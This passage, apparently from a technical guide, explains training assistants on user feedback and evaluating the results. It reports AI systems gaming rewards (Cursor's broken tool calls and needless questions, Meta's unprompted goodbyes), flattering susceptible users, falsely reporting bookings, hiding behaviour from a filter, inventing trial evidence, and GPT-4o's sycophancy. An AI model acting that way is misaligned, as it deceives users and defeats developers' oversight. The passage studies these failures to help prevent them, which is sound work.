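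The assistant's developers can use their expert reviews to test the first step on their own product. Under the stricter labelling rule, about 10% of the logged exchanges have a complaint, so 2,000 randomly chosen reviews should include about 200 exchanges with complaints, each with an expert's corrected answer. For each, the developers could generate one rewrite with the complaint and one without it, then ask a specialist which is closer to the expert's correction, without revealing which rewrite used the complaint. If the specialist prefers the rewrite that used the complaint in 60% of 200 cases, the standard error is about 3.5 points, which is precise enough to show that the complaints improve the rewrites.

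## Using user signals as a reward

The methods described so far mostly learn from answers that are already in the log. Developers can also use a user signal as the reward for new answers in reinforcement learning, which makes errors in the signal much more harmful. A reward model that badly overrates one answer in a hundred can still be accurate on average. But when training favours the highest-scoring answers, the AI system learns to produce the overrated ones.

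Suppose the policy writes four answers to each prompt, the reward model picks the best, and the policy learns to write more answers like those picked. If the reward model overrates 1% of answers enough to prefer them to all others, it will pick one of them for 3.9% of prompts. Once the policy writes such answers 3.9% of the time, the reward model will pick them for 15% of prompts in the next round, then 47%, then 92%. The average reward rises in every round. This is *over-optimisation*, continuing to raise a measured reward after the quality it stands for has stopped improving.

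### Meta's reward for hearts

Meta tried using the hearts that users attach to its chatbot's messages as a reward. Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because they predicted whether new users would still be active in their second week. When the share of messages with a heart on a user's first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds of staying were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs up. This is only a correlation. People who already like the chatbot may be more likely both to leave hearts and to return.

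The team trained the reward model on a million messages to predict whether each would get a heart. They treated every message without a heart as a negative example, although many satisfied users leave no signal. Only about 0.1% of messages get hearts, so a random sample of a million would have contained about 1,000. The team therefore raised the share of messages with hearts in the training data to 10%. At Meta's rate, the log in the running example would also contain about 1,000 hearts, half the number of expert reviews.

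Resampling changes what the scores mean. In production the odds of a heart are 1 to 999, and in the training data they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. To recover the production probability, developers have to divide the predicted odds by 111. For a predicted probability *p*, this gives

$$p_{\text{production}}=\frac{p}{p+111(1-p)}$$

| Predicted probability of a heart | Probability in production |
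|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 7.5% |

Even a message with a score of 50% would get no heart more than 99% of the time. The correction preserves the order of the answers but changes the distances between them. Raising the score from 10% to 50% adds 0.8 percentage points to the chance of a heart in production, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds 6.6. These distances matter when developers add the score to other rewards.

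The reward model predicted well. Its AUC on later conversations was 85%, and across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts in live tests. Han and colleagues concluded that Meta could use it, alongside other checks, to decide which versions to release. However, none of those ten versions had been trained directly to earn hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the score would predict hearts for a version that had been. The team also found that the reward model was poor at telling factual answers from false ones.

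### What the policy learned

The team then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, using three reward models. Two of these, for helpfulness and safety, had learned from expert annotators' comparisons and had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The third, for hearts, had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. For each prompt, the model generated four answers and trained on the best, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Meta compared the three versions in a live test with about a million prompts each.

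| Measure | Hearts weight 0 | Hearts weight 0.1 | Hearts weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, these gains mean about 1,097 and 1,280 hearts per million prompts instead of 1,000. The 95% interval for the smaller gain runs from 0.7% to 18.7%, and for the larger one from 18.7% to 37.4%. The true intervals are probably wider, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent even though one person may send many.

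The paper's introduction describes the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which the table doesn't support. Helpfulness fell with each increase in the weight on hearts, though the size of the 16% drop that Han and colleagues report is hard to interpret because the helpfulness score has no natural zero. Both trained versions also had more safety violations.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone with more exclamation marks, while the length of answers hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the highest weight also began ending conversations for no reason, with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!" When one user typed gibberish several times, it said goodbye after every message. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

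The goodbyes came from a real pattern in the data. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. This pattern is useful for prediction, but the farewell didn't cause the user's satisfaction, and a policy can add a farewell to any message.

The extra goodbyes explain little of the gain in hearts. If goodbyes received hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%. Most of the 28% gain must have come from something else, probably the warmer tone. It is harder to judge whether that tone was an improvement. Some users may prefer a friendlier chatbot, but the lower helpfulness scores suggest that the warmth made it less helpful.

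The training set-up may have made the goodbyes more likely. Each reward model scored answers to its own set of prompts, so an answer scored for hearts had no helpfulness score that could lower its reward for a needless goodbye. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high, but they didn't test this.

### Cursor's real-time training

Meta's reward model learned from old conversations. Cursor instead collects new reactions after each update and trains on those. It first did this with Tab, its code-completion model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If a programmer accepts with probability *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

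$$0.75\,p-0.25\,(1-p)=p-0.25$$

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The trained model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these changes give 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01, so for the same amount of coding, programmers would accept about as many suggestions as before and dismiss fewer bad ones.

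The training method needs *on-policy* data, meaning data from the current version of the model, because it estimates how the average reward would change if each of that version's choices became slightly more likely. User reactions to an older version cover choices the current version may rarely make, and don't cover any behavior it has just learned.

In March 2026 Cursor described the same approach for Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle takes about five hours:

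1. The editor records how users respond to the current version.
2. Cursor turns billions of tokens of these interactions into rewards.
3. Training adjusts all of the model's weights.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark.
5. If the tests show no significant regression, Cursor releases it to users.

Jackson and colleagues report three changes from a live comparison using Composer 1.5. The agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. These changes are small but plausible. However, the company is reporting on its own product and gives no sample sizes or error ranges. It also doesn't make clear whether the first two figures are relative changes or percentage points.

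### Two exploits and their repairs

Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. One involved *tool calls*, which it must format correctly to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid call, so Composer began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Training encouraged broken calls even though they never earned a reward, probably because valid attempts at hard tasks usually failed and got negative rewards. This would have made valid attempts less probable and shifted probability to the broken calls, which got no negative rewards because Cursor had removed them from the data. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping these examples and counting them as negative.

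The second exploit involved clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a question instead. Suppose an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 otherwise, while a question earns 0. Composer would then maximize its expected reward by asking whenever the user is less than 50% likely to keep the edit, even if the request is clear. A penalty of 0.2 per question would lower that threshold to 40%.

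Cursor noticed the problem because it was monitoring how often Composer edited code, and that rate was falling. Jackson and colleagues say they changed the reward to stabilise the rate, but they don't give the new formula. The case resembles Tab's reward of 0 for showing nothing, except that showing nothing was often the right choice for Tab, while a coding agent that avoids writing code isn't much use.

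In an unrelated experiment in *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small language-model judge learned to ask needless questions too. They also learned to repeat themselves and write far too much. Better filters and a reward based on length prevented some of these tricks but led to others. The same tricks worked less well on a stronger judge that wasn't used for training.

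Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes cheating harder to hide, because real users have work to do and will object. This argument is good for failures that users notice, such as an agent that won't write code, but much weaker for failures they miss, such as the security vulnerabilities found in saved code in the coding logs discussed earlier.

A single reward for a long task also gives little information about individual mistakes, since one failed tool call among hundreds barely changes it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore added a written hint, such as a list of the available tools, at the point of the mistake. Training then works much like the self-distillation described in the previous section, with the hint in place of the user's reply, and corrects only that turn.

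### Direct signals or a reward model

Meta and Cursor worked on such different products that their results can't show which approach is better. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) compares the approaches more directly in live tests of a video recommender at Kuaishou. One version learned from a reward model, one from users' actual reactions, and one from both.

| Change in the main app | Reward model | User reactions | Both |
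|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Accounts followed | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% |

The report describes reward models as vulnerable to reward hacking and direct reactions as a way to reduce the risk. These results don't settle whether that is true, because a recommender that exploited its users could also raise both measures. Direct reactions weren't clearly better in these results. The reward model also had a practical drawback, as Kuaishou only had the resources to generate and score new recommendations for 1% of users.

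A reward model can score answers that nobody has seen, so developers can train against it without exposing users to each experiment. Training directly on user reactions requires some users to receive bad answers first. This is a strong reason to use a reward model for an assistant that gives advice about money or health.

### Learning which users to flatter

In the examples so far, the policy learned habits that appeared across many users. A policy can also learn to treat some users differently, which is harder to detect. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. Over several rounds, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its latest answers.

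In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as returning to drug use. Susceptible users gave a thumbs-up if the chatbot encouraged them, while the others preferred sound advice. Text describing each user contained clues about which group they were in. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and continued to behave properly with everyone else.

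A small minority of susceptible users is enough to reinforce the behaviour because the other users' feedback doesn't discourage it. Suppose sound advice gets approval from 80% of ordinary users but only 10% of susceptible ones, who make up 2% of the total. A policy that encouraged everybody would lose far more approval than it gained. But if it can identify the susceptible users and encourages only them, their approval might rise to 90% while everyone else's stays at 80%. Overall approval then rises from 78.6% to 80.2%, which would look like a modest success in a live test.

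Mixing ordinary safety data into training reduced the harmful behaviour only a little, even when it made up 75% of the data. But it improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety data, those tests detected no difference between the original model and one trained with 2% of users susceptible.

The other safeguard was a second language model that removed harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in one setting it led to a different harmful behavior. A booking assistant used a tool that always failed, and users couldn't see the error. The assistant learned to say that the booking had gone through when it was trained without the filter, but when trained with it, learned to talk users out of the trip, for example by mentioning the weather, which the filter was less likely to catch.

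These were small models from 2024, and the researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable. The experiments show that training on approval can produce this behaviour, but not how often it would happen with real users. Data from Claude users, reported in *Who's in Charge?*, suggest that real feedback would miss harms users don't recognise. Approval was above average in conversations where users appeared to adopt false beliefs, but below average in those where users acted on the assistant's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret.

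### Later experiments on approval

Several teams have since found similar effects with newer models, though still mostly with simulated people. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained assistants on 20,000 simulated conversations and found that 10% biased users was enough to make the assistants less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts, then trained the models on the versions a simulated audience preferred.

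El and Zou's most striking figure is a 188.6% increase in disinformation on social media, where the share of one model's posts with disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%. With the same training, the other model's share fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Most of the other measures of harm rose, usually by a few percentage points or less. El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches, who chose the trained model's version in 56% of 925 cases, so training on a simulated audience produced pitches that persuaded real people.

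The effect was much larger when the reward was a change in the listener's beliefs. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models argue for conviction in historical criminal trials, using a fixed list of evidence. A simulated juror reported how likely it was to convict after each of three rounds. When the juror was hard to persuade, 100 training steps raised the juror's average shift in belief from 0.49 to 0.86 for a 4-billion-parameter model, and invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

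After extra training to recognise fabricated claims, the model could identify them almost perfectly, but it used about as many misleading or coercive strategies as before. This suggests that making a policy more knowledgeable may not make it resist a bad reward.

In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) also studied susceptible users. Their simulated users asked whether a delusional idea was true, and summaries of earlier chats showed whether each user trusted AI or was sceptical of it. The reward favoured sensible answers for sceptical users and agreement for trusting ones. A model trained by reinforcement learning learned to treat the two groups differently, but the reasoning it wrote before answering rarely mentioned this, so a developer who read only that reasoning would probably have missed the problem.

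The researchers also tried *prompt optimisation*, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the policy's instructions to raise its reward, without changing its weights. The strategy appeared in plain words in the instructions. When a model removed those lines, agreement with delusions fell and the answers improved in quality. The method didn't always match reinforcement learning, and in most runs the researchers had explicitly asked for ways to exploit the reward.

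That limitation matters little to a developer who wants to find flaws before training, because reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls as prompt optimisation. The assistant's developers could run prompt optimisation against their planned reward and read the instructions it produces. If those instructions include ending every answer with a warm goodbye, the developers have found Meta's problem without running reinforcement learning.

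### Weighted sums and limits

The simplest way to combine user approval with explicit feedback is a weighted sum. Suppose someone asks the assistant whether a late payment could affect their credit record. Answer A correctly warns that it could, and answer B tells them not to worry. The explicit score, which comes from a reward model trained on the expert reviews, has a weight of 0.7. The approval score, a prediction of how users will react, has a weight of 0.3.

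| Answer | Explicit score | Approval score | Weighted sum | Explicit score at least 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: gives the warning | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.690 | Yes |
| B: reassures the user | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.705 | No |

Although accuracy has more than twice the weight of approval, the weighted sum is higher for B, the wrong answer, because B's lead in approval is large enough to make up for its lower accuracy. Requiring an explicit score of at least 0.8 before approval counts would exclude B.

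Lowering the weight on approval to 0.1 would also put A ahead, by 0.650 to 0.515. But a weighted sum always lets a large enough gain in approval make up for a loss of accuracy. With weights of 0.7 on the explicit score and 0.1 on approval, a gain of 0.7 in approval makes up for a loss of 0.1 in the explicit score. During training, the policy will tend to find answers that gain more reward from approval than they lose from inaccuracy.

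A penalty for bad behaviour works the same way. Wei and colleagues subtracted 0.3 from the reward for each misleading or coercive strategy the model used. The smaller model then used 57% fewer of these strategies, but its persuasiveness improved by only 27%, compared with about 75% without the penalty. Starting from honest examples written by a stronger model gave better results on both measures. The reduction may be overstated, because the same language model played the juror, applied the penalty and counted the strategies afterwards. The policy may have partly learned to use strategies that the judging model didn't recognise.

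A limit that applies only to the average explicit score can hide serious failures. If 95% of answers score 0.9 and the other 5%, all about refusals, score 0.1, the average is 0.86, which is above the limit of 0.8. Developers should therefore apply the limit to each answer, or at least to each sensitive topic.

The explicit score is an estimate, and training will exploit its errors too. Suppose it has random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. An answer that deserves 0.6 then has a 2.3% chance of scoring above 0.8. If the policy writes 64 such answers with independent errors, there is a 77% chance that at least one scores above 0.8. A higher limit leaves a margin for these errors, but if it is too high, almost no answers pass and the approval score has no effect.

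### Penalties for drift and fresh data

If *r* is the reward and β the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy is

$$\pi(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If two answers are equally good and equally likely at the start, but the reward model overrates one by 0.5, the overrated answer ends up about 148 times as likely as the other with β = 0.1, and only 2.7 times as likely with β = 0.5. The same formula applies when an answer really is better by 0.5, so the stronger penalty from a higher β holds back good changes as much as bad ones.

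In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a model trained with a flawed automatic grader exploited it in 49.8% of cases under one type of prompt. A stronger drift penalty suppressed the exploit, but it also removed most of the benefit of training, keeping accuracy within three points of the untrained model's. A weaker penalty may not be enough, since Meta used one and still got the needless goodbyes. The penalty helps limit how far an undetected error can spread, but developers can't use it to decide which changes to keep.

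Fresh data from the current model can correct a different kind of error. Meta's reward model was trained on goodbyes that came at the natural end of a conversation. If it had also been trained on users' reactions to unwanted goodbyes, it could have learned that those received few hearts. Frequent updates also make it easier to notice a sudden change in behaviour, such as Composer's falling rate of edits.

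Collecting fresh data doesn't help when users like the harmful answer. Williams and colleagues collected new feedback on the latest model in every round, and the model learned from it which users to encourage. Each round strengthened the behaviour because the simulated users approved of it, and only a judgement from someone else could have counted against it.

### Explicit feedback as a veto

The most direct protection is to let explicit feedback override approval. In the running example, the reward model trained on expert reviews would reject answers that score below the limit, and predicted approval would help rank the rest. Users could then influence tone, length and format, which they judge well, without deciding whether a tax answer is correct or a refusal is justified.

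Ordinary explicit training may not be enough for this, because a veto works only on problems that the reviewers were asked to judge. *Who's in Charge?* tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, using 360 artificial prompts in which users invited the assistant to confirm a doubtful belief or make a personal decision for them. Picking the model's highest-scored answer from as many as 32 barely changed the share of harmful responses. The model neither shared nor corrected for the apparent bias of users' thumbs ratings.

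The reviews also need to cover the policy's new answers. The original 2,000 describe how the assistant behaved before training, so they may include no examples of a habit it learned during training. If the developers reserve 100 reviews for each major update and choose answers at random, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a problem that affects 3% of answers. For a problem that affects 0.2%, such as flattery aimed at a small group of users, the chance is only 18%.

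Developers can make experts more likely to find bad answers by sending them the answers whose predicted approval has risen most compared with the starting model's answer to the same prompt, especially where the explicit score has fallen or stayed the same. The experts should also see the earlier conversation and any stored information about the user, because an answer that seems supportive on its own may be dangerous for that user. When the experts find a bad answer, developers can add their correction to the next round of training and check whether the reward model would now reject similar answers.

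## Testing whether the combination helped

A model trained on both kinds of feedback can score better on every measure its developers track and still give worse answers. OpenAI released such a model in April 2025, after good results in offline tests and live trials. To avoid the same mistake, the assistant's developers need expert judgements that weren't used in training, simpler models to compare against, and at least one measure that the model wasn't trained to improve.

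### Dividing the expert reviews

In the schedule described earlier, the developers train on 1,400 of the 2,000 reviews, use 200 to guide decisions and keep 400 for the final test. If they pick those 400 purely at random, the test will probably be too easy.

People come back with similar questions, so if a user's exchanges appear in both the training data and the test set, the model may do well because it was trained on that user's invoices. The developers should keep all of a user's exchanges, including the logged ones, together in either the training data or the test set.

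The assistant's developers should also split their data by date, because the model will have to answer future questions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes reward models for Meta's social chatbots, trained on batches of human comparisons. A model trained on data up to September 2024 ranked 72.5% of pairs correctly in the September batch, but only 57.2% in October's and 55.8% in November's. On comparisons from live chats with annotators, its accuracy fell from 60.8% to about 50%, no better than guessing. A random split of the September data would have hidden this drop. The developers could train on reviews and logs up to August, tune on September's reviews and test on October's.

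Researchers can test a reward model against stored expert verdicts, because the model only has to score answers the experts have already read. Testing a policy requires experts to judge the new answers it writes, though their earlier corrections can speed up this work.

### Reusing the trusted set

Developers could use the same reviews to build an error table, tune a filter, set the weight given to the log and decide when to stop training. Each use fits the model a little more closely to those reviews. If the developers then test the model on the same reviews, the result will look better than it should.

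Suppose a developer tries 20 filter settings that are all equally good and tests each resulting reward model on the same 400 reviews. If any two models differ in correctness on a tenth of the reviews, the best of the 20 will score about two percentage points higher than a typical one by luck alone. Reporting that score as the benefit of filtering would be a mistake, because the gain comes from picking the highest of 20 noisy scores.

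Learned weighting is a more direct case, because the weights are chosen to lower the loss on the trusted set. A filter tuned to agree with the experts also indirectly passes on their verdicts, including any mistakes.

The developers should run the final test only after settling on a method. If they change the method because they dislike the result and then test again, the 400 reviews have become tuning data, and the developers need new reviews for the final test.

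### What to compare

The developers need at least four models:

- one trained on the reviews only;
- one trained on the log only;
- one trained on both, pooled without any weighting or correction;
- one trained with the proposed method.

The last three approaches should each be trained on 10,000, 100,000 and all of the roughly one million exchanges, which brings the total to ten runs. All four approaches need equally careful tuning. Repeating the most important runs with different random starting points would show how much scores vary by chance.

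The developers should then add errors to the full log and train those three models again. Flipping a random 20% of the labels should do about as much damage as cutting the log to 360,000 exchanges, according to the discount formula given earlier. If the damage is much greater, the method handles even random errors badly.

Systematic errors need a separate test. Flipping 10,000 labels at random, or 1% of the log, should hardly matter. The developers could also flip 10,000 labels within one topic of 20,000 exchanges, marking answers as bad whenever they correctly tell users that they owe money. This would raise the overall noise rate by about as much, but the model might learn to hide debts from users.

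| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| The proposed method only matches the reviews alone | The log added nothing, or the test is too small to show it |
| It only matches the log alone | The reviews added nothing on the cases tested |
| It only matches simple pooling | The extra machinery isn't needed |
| Its scores level off as the log grows | Systematic errors may limit what the log can add |
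| Its scores fall as the log grows | The log is outweighing the reviews and has systematic errors |
| It withstands random flips but not the flips about debts | It averages out errors but can't recognise a consistent mistake |

For the reasons given earlier, the last result is the most likely for any method that identifies errors from patterns in the log itself.

### How many comparisons

To compare two policies, experts read both answers to the same prompt in random order, without knowing which model wrote which, and choose the better one. To distinguish a true win rate of 50% plus *d* for the new model from 50%, the developers need roughly

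$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times0.25}{d^2}$$

comparisons. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so that two equally good models would produce a false alarm one time in 20. The 0.84 gives the test 80% *power*, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five.

| True win rate | Comparisons needed | Expert time at 15 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,900 | 1,225 hours |
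| 55% | 780 | 195 hours |
| 60% | 190 | 48 hours |
| 65% | 85 | 21 hours |

With 400 prompts, the developers could reliably detect only a win rate of about 57% or more. They can add prompts from the log's latest month, which don't need existing reviews because experts will judge the new answers. If experts judge a fifth of the pairs to be ties and the developers exclude them, getting 780 usable comparisons requires about 980 prompts. A model judge is cheaper than experts but misses some real fixes, so it is safer to combine its verdicts with the experts' through prediction-powered inference, which can make the experts' estimate more precise, than to replace the experts.

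Errors in the experts' verdicts also hide improvements. If a random 20% are wrong, a true win rate of 55% looks like 53%, and the developers need nearly 2,200 comparisons to detect it. Nie and colleagues saw this effect when three annotators judged each pair in a set of chatbot answers. Measured against one annotator's label per pair, an untrained reward model scored 59.0% and the trained versions scored between 58.9% and 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to about 71%. Those pairs are probably easier, so the 71% doesn't describe the reward model's accuracy in general, but the comparison shows that the single labels were too noisy to reveal the gain.

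### Harm in small groups of cases

A new model could win 55% of comparisons overall but only 20% on prompts that call for a refusal, if those make up one prompt in twenty and it wins 57% on the rest. A test of 780 prompts would include about 39 that call for a refusal, and the new model would win about eight of them. The harm would be easy to see, but only if somebody counted those prompts separately.

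Averages can hide large differences. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked what to do in their own lives, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships made up 12% of the conversations, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones, and Anthropic focused its new training on them. Claude was also sycophantic in 18% of conversations where the user pushed back, twice the rate in the others.

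The developers should choose their groups, or *slices*, before seeing any results. They could start with topics where experts and users disagreed in earlier reviews, then add cases where a wrong answer would be harmful, such as medical or financial advice. Conversations in which users object to a correct answer should be a separate slice.

Each slice needs enough cases to support a decision. Detecting a fall to a 40% win rate takes about 190 comparisons, so ten slices would take about 1,900. With 20 independent slices and a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. A bad result in one slice should therefore lead to more reviews of that kind of case, unless the harm is serious enough to stop the release at once.

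### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o passed most of the tests the company relied on. The company trains and tests many small changes separately, then combines them into one model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), this update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT.

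OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. A new reward can reduce an old one's influence even if the old one stays the same, as with the weighted sums described earlier.

Offline tests generally looked good, as did the *A/B tests*, in which OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It released the model despite the testers' doubts because users had responded well.

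The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear that besides flattering people, the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The company promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release, even when those concerns rest on testers' impressions and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, introduce a trial phase for volunteers and explain even subtle updates.

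### What the thumbs reward can be blamed for

OpenAI wrote that ratings can favour agreeable answers and had likely amplified the shift. It added that each of the changes may have contributed, and that memory sometimes makes sycophancy worse. It has not published a version of the update trained without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the problem that reward caused.

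OpenAI's two accounts also leave some doubt about what was new. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the longer account, describes thumbs ratings as an ordinary part of how the company teaches its models, and attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The ratings may have influenced earlier models in some other way.

OpenAI could have separated the causes by training the full update and three other versions, each leaving out one change (user feedback, memory or fresher data). Comparing those four models would show how much each change mattered when the other two were present. Training all eight combinations would also show whether two changes that were harmless alone became harmful together, as the company suspects.

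Some sycophancy exists without any reward based on user feedback. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Models that had only learned to predict text rarely abandoned an answer because a user objected, but every version with further training abandoned answers for this reason. Developers who find sycophancy in a new model therefore can't blame user feedback until they have compared the model with a version that differs only in the use of that feedback.

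Still, Meta's experience makes the suspected mechanism plausible. Nie and colleagues found that thumbs-ups, like the hearts discussed earlier, often came at the end of a conversation, and that users often didn't rate useful clarifying questions. They concluded that models trained to predict these reactions were unsuitable as direct rewards, and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help rank sampled answers.

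### Sycophancy tests since 2025

OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward when training its next major model, GPT-5. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the score on an offline test fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying ones. But OpenAI doesn't say whether a different grader did the testing. If the same grader was used for both training and testing, the model may have partly learned to be sycophantic in ways that grader doesn't detect.

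OpenAI also continued to learn from user behaviour when it trained GPT-5's *router*, the component that chooses which model answers each request. It used signals such as when users switched models, along with measured correctness. A badly trained router may send a question to the wrong model, but it has less scope for flattery than a model that writes the answer.

OpenAI later added tests for related harms to its standard checks, starting with GPT-5.1, which it evaluated for emotional reliance and for how it handles conversations with users who show signs of delusion or mania. By then OpenAI had worked with more than 170 mental health experts on how ChatGPT responds to distress.

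OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a more general check. The company takes recent conversations, removes the last answer and has the new model write another. It then estimates how often the model will misbehave and compares this forecast with the rate after release. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by a factor of about ten. The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and it doesn't show how users would react to the new answers.

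Outside researchers can do something similar with public data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 WildChat conversations to predict misalignment rates, and their predictions were within roughly a factor of three of the real rates on average. Their 19 categories include emotional reliance but not sycophancy, so a developer who wants to measure it would have to add a grader.

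User complaints can also supply test cases. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI collected conversations in which users had flagged factual errors and checked whether the new model repeated them. It repeated them significantly less often than GPT-5.5, though it made only slightly fewer errors overall. This kind of test can make a new model look better than it is, because the cases include answers that an older model got wrong by chance. The assistant's developers can reduce this bias by having the old model answer the same prompts again.

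Academic tests of sycophancy measure several different behaviours. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses separate tests for whether a model drops a correct answer under pressure, echoes users' opinions, or protects their self-image. A model could do well on the first test and badly on the third.

A good test must also allow the model to agree when the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes SycoDrift, a test that labels each user claim for validity so that the grader can distinguish justified agreement from flattery. The assistant's developers could build a small version from their reviews by taking 200 answers that experts approved and 200 that experts corrected, then adding a user's objection to each. The model should keep the first 200 answers and change the others, so a model that never changes its answers would pass only half of the test.

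### Measures that training didn't target

An A/B test assigns users at random, so it can show that the new model caused a change in behaviour. But if the developers trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, a rise in thumbs-ups confirms only that the training worked. Suppose the answers solve 60% of users' problems before and after an update, while a warmer tone raises the approval rate from 60% to 66%. A larger test would measure the six-point gain more precisely, but the answers would still solve the same number of problems. The offline score that predicted live hearts at Meta has the same limitation, since both measure hearts.

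A different measure can reveal the problem. When Nie and colleagues compared the twelfth version of their chatbot with the previous one on user traffic, the reward model scored the new answers higher 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was only 43.7%. In a week-long live test, the share of people using the chatbot barely changed, and active users used it 2.9% less. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, though that threshold is based largely on this one failure. Usage was the right outcome for Meta to measure, but it would be a poor final test for the assistant because flattery can also bring people back.

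Later outcomes are often better measures. The developers could count how many users ask about the same bill again within a week, or how many have to contact a person. If the old rate is 20%, detecting a fall to 18% takes about 6,000 users in each group, which is easy with a large log. Some users may not ask again because they gave up, so the developers should also use a second measure.

Expert review can catch wrong answers that satisfied the user, provided the experts don't know which model wrote them. Users can report outcomes the experts can't see, so a week after the exchange, the developers could ask a random sample from both groups whether the advice turned out to be right. They should also compare the groups' response rates, because disappointed users may be less likely to reply. Anthropic similarly proposes follow-up interviews because chat transcripts don't show what people did with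 the guidance.

These measures remain independent only while nobody trains on them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would weigh long-term satisfaction much more heavily when using feedback. If that means using delayed ratings as a reward, the company will need another measure to check the result.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rises but expert verdicts don't | The model has learned to please users | Send experts the answers whose approval rose most |
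| The reward score jumps while later outcomes stall | Over-optimisation | Test earlier versions from the same training run |
| The gain vanishes on recent exchanges | The old test shared users or dates with training | Split again by user and date |
| The gain vanishes on new reviews | The developers reused the trusted set | Repeat the comparison on reviews nobody has used |
| The overall score rises but refusals get worse | Users' mistakes outweighed the experts | Review more refusals and correct their logged labels |
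| Testers are uneasy although the numbers look good | No test covers the behaviour they noticed | Delay the release and write one |
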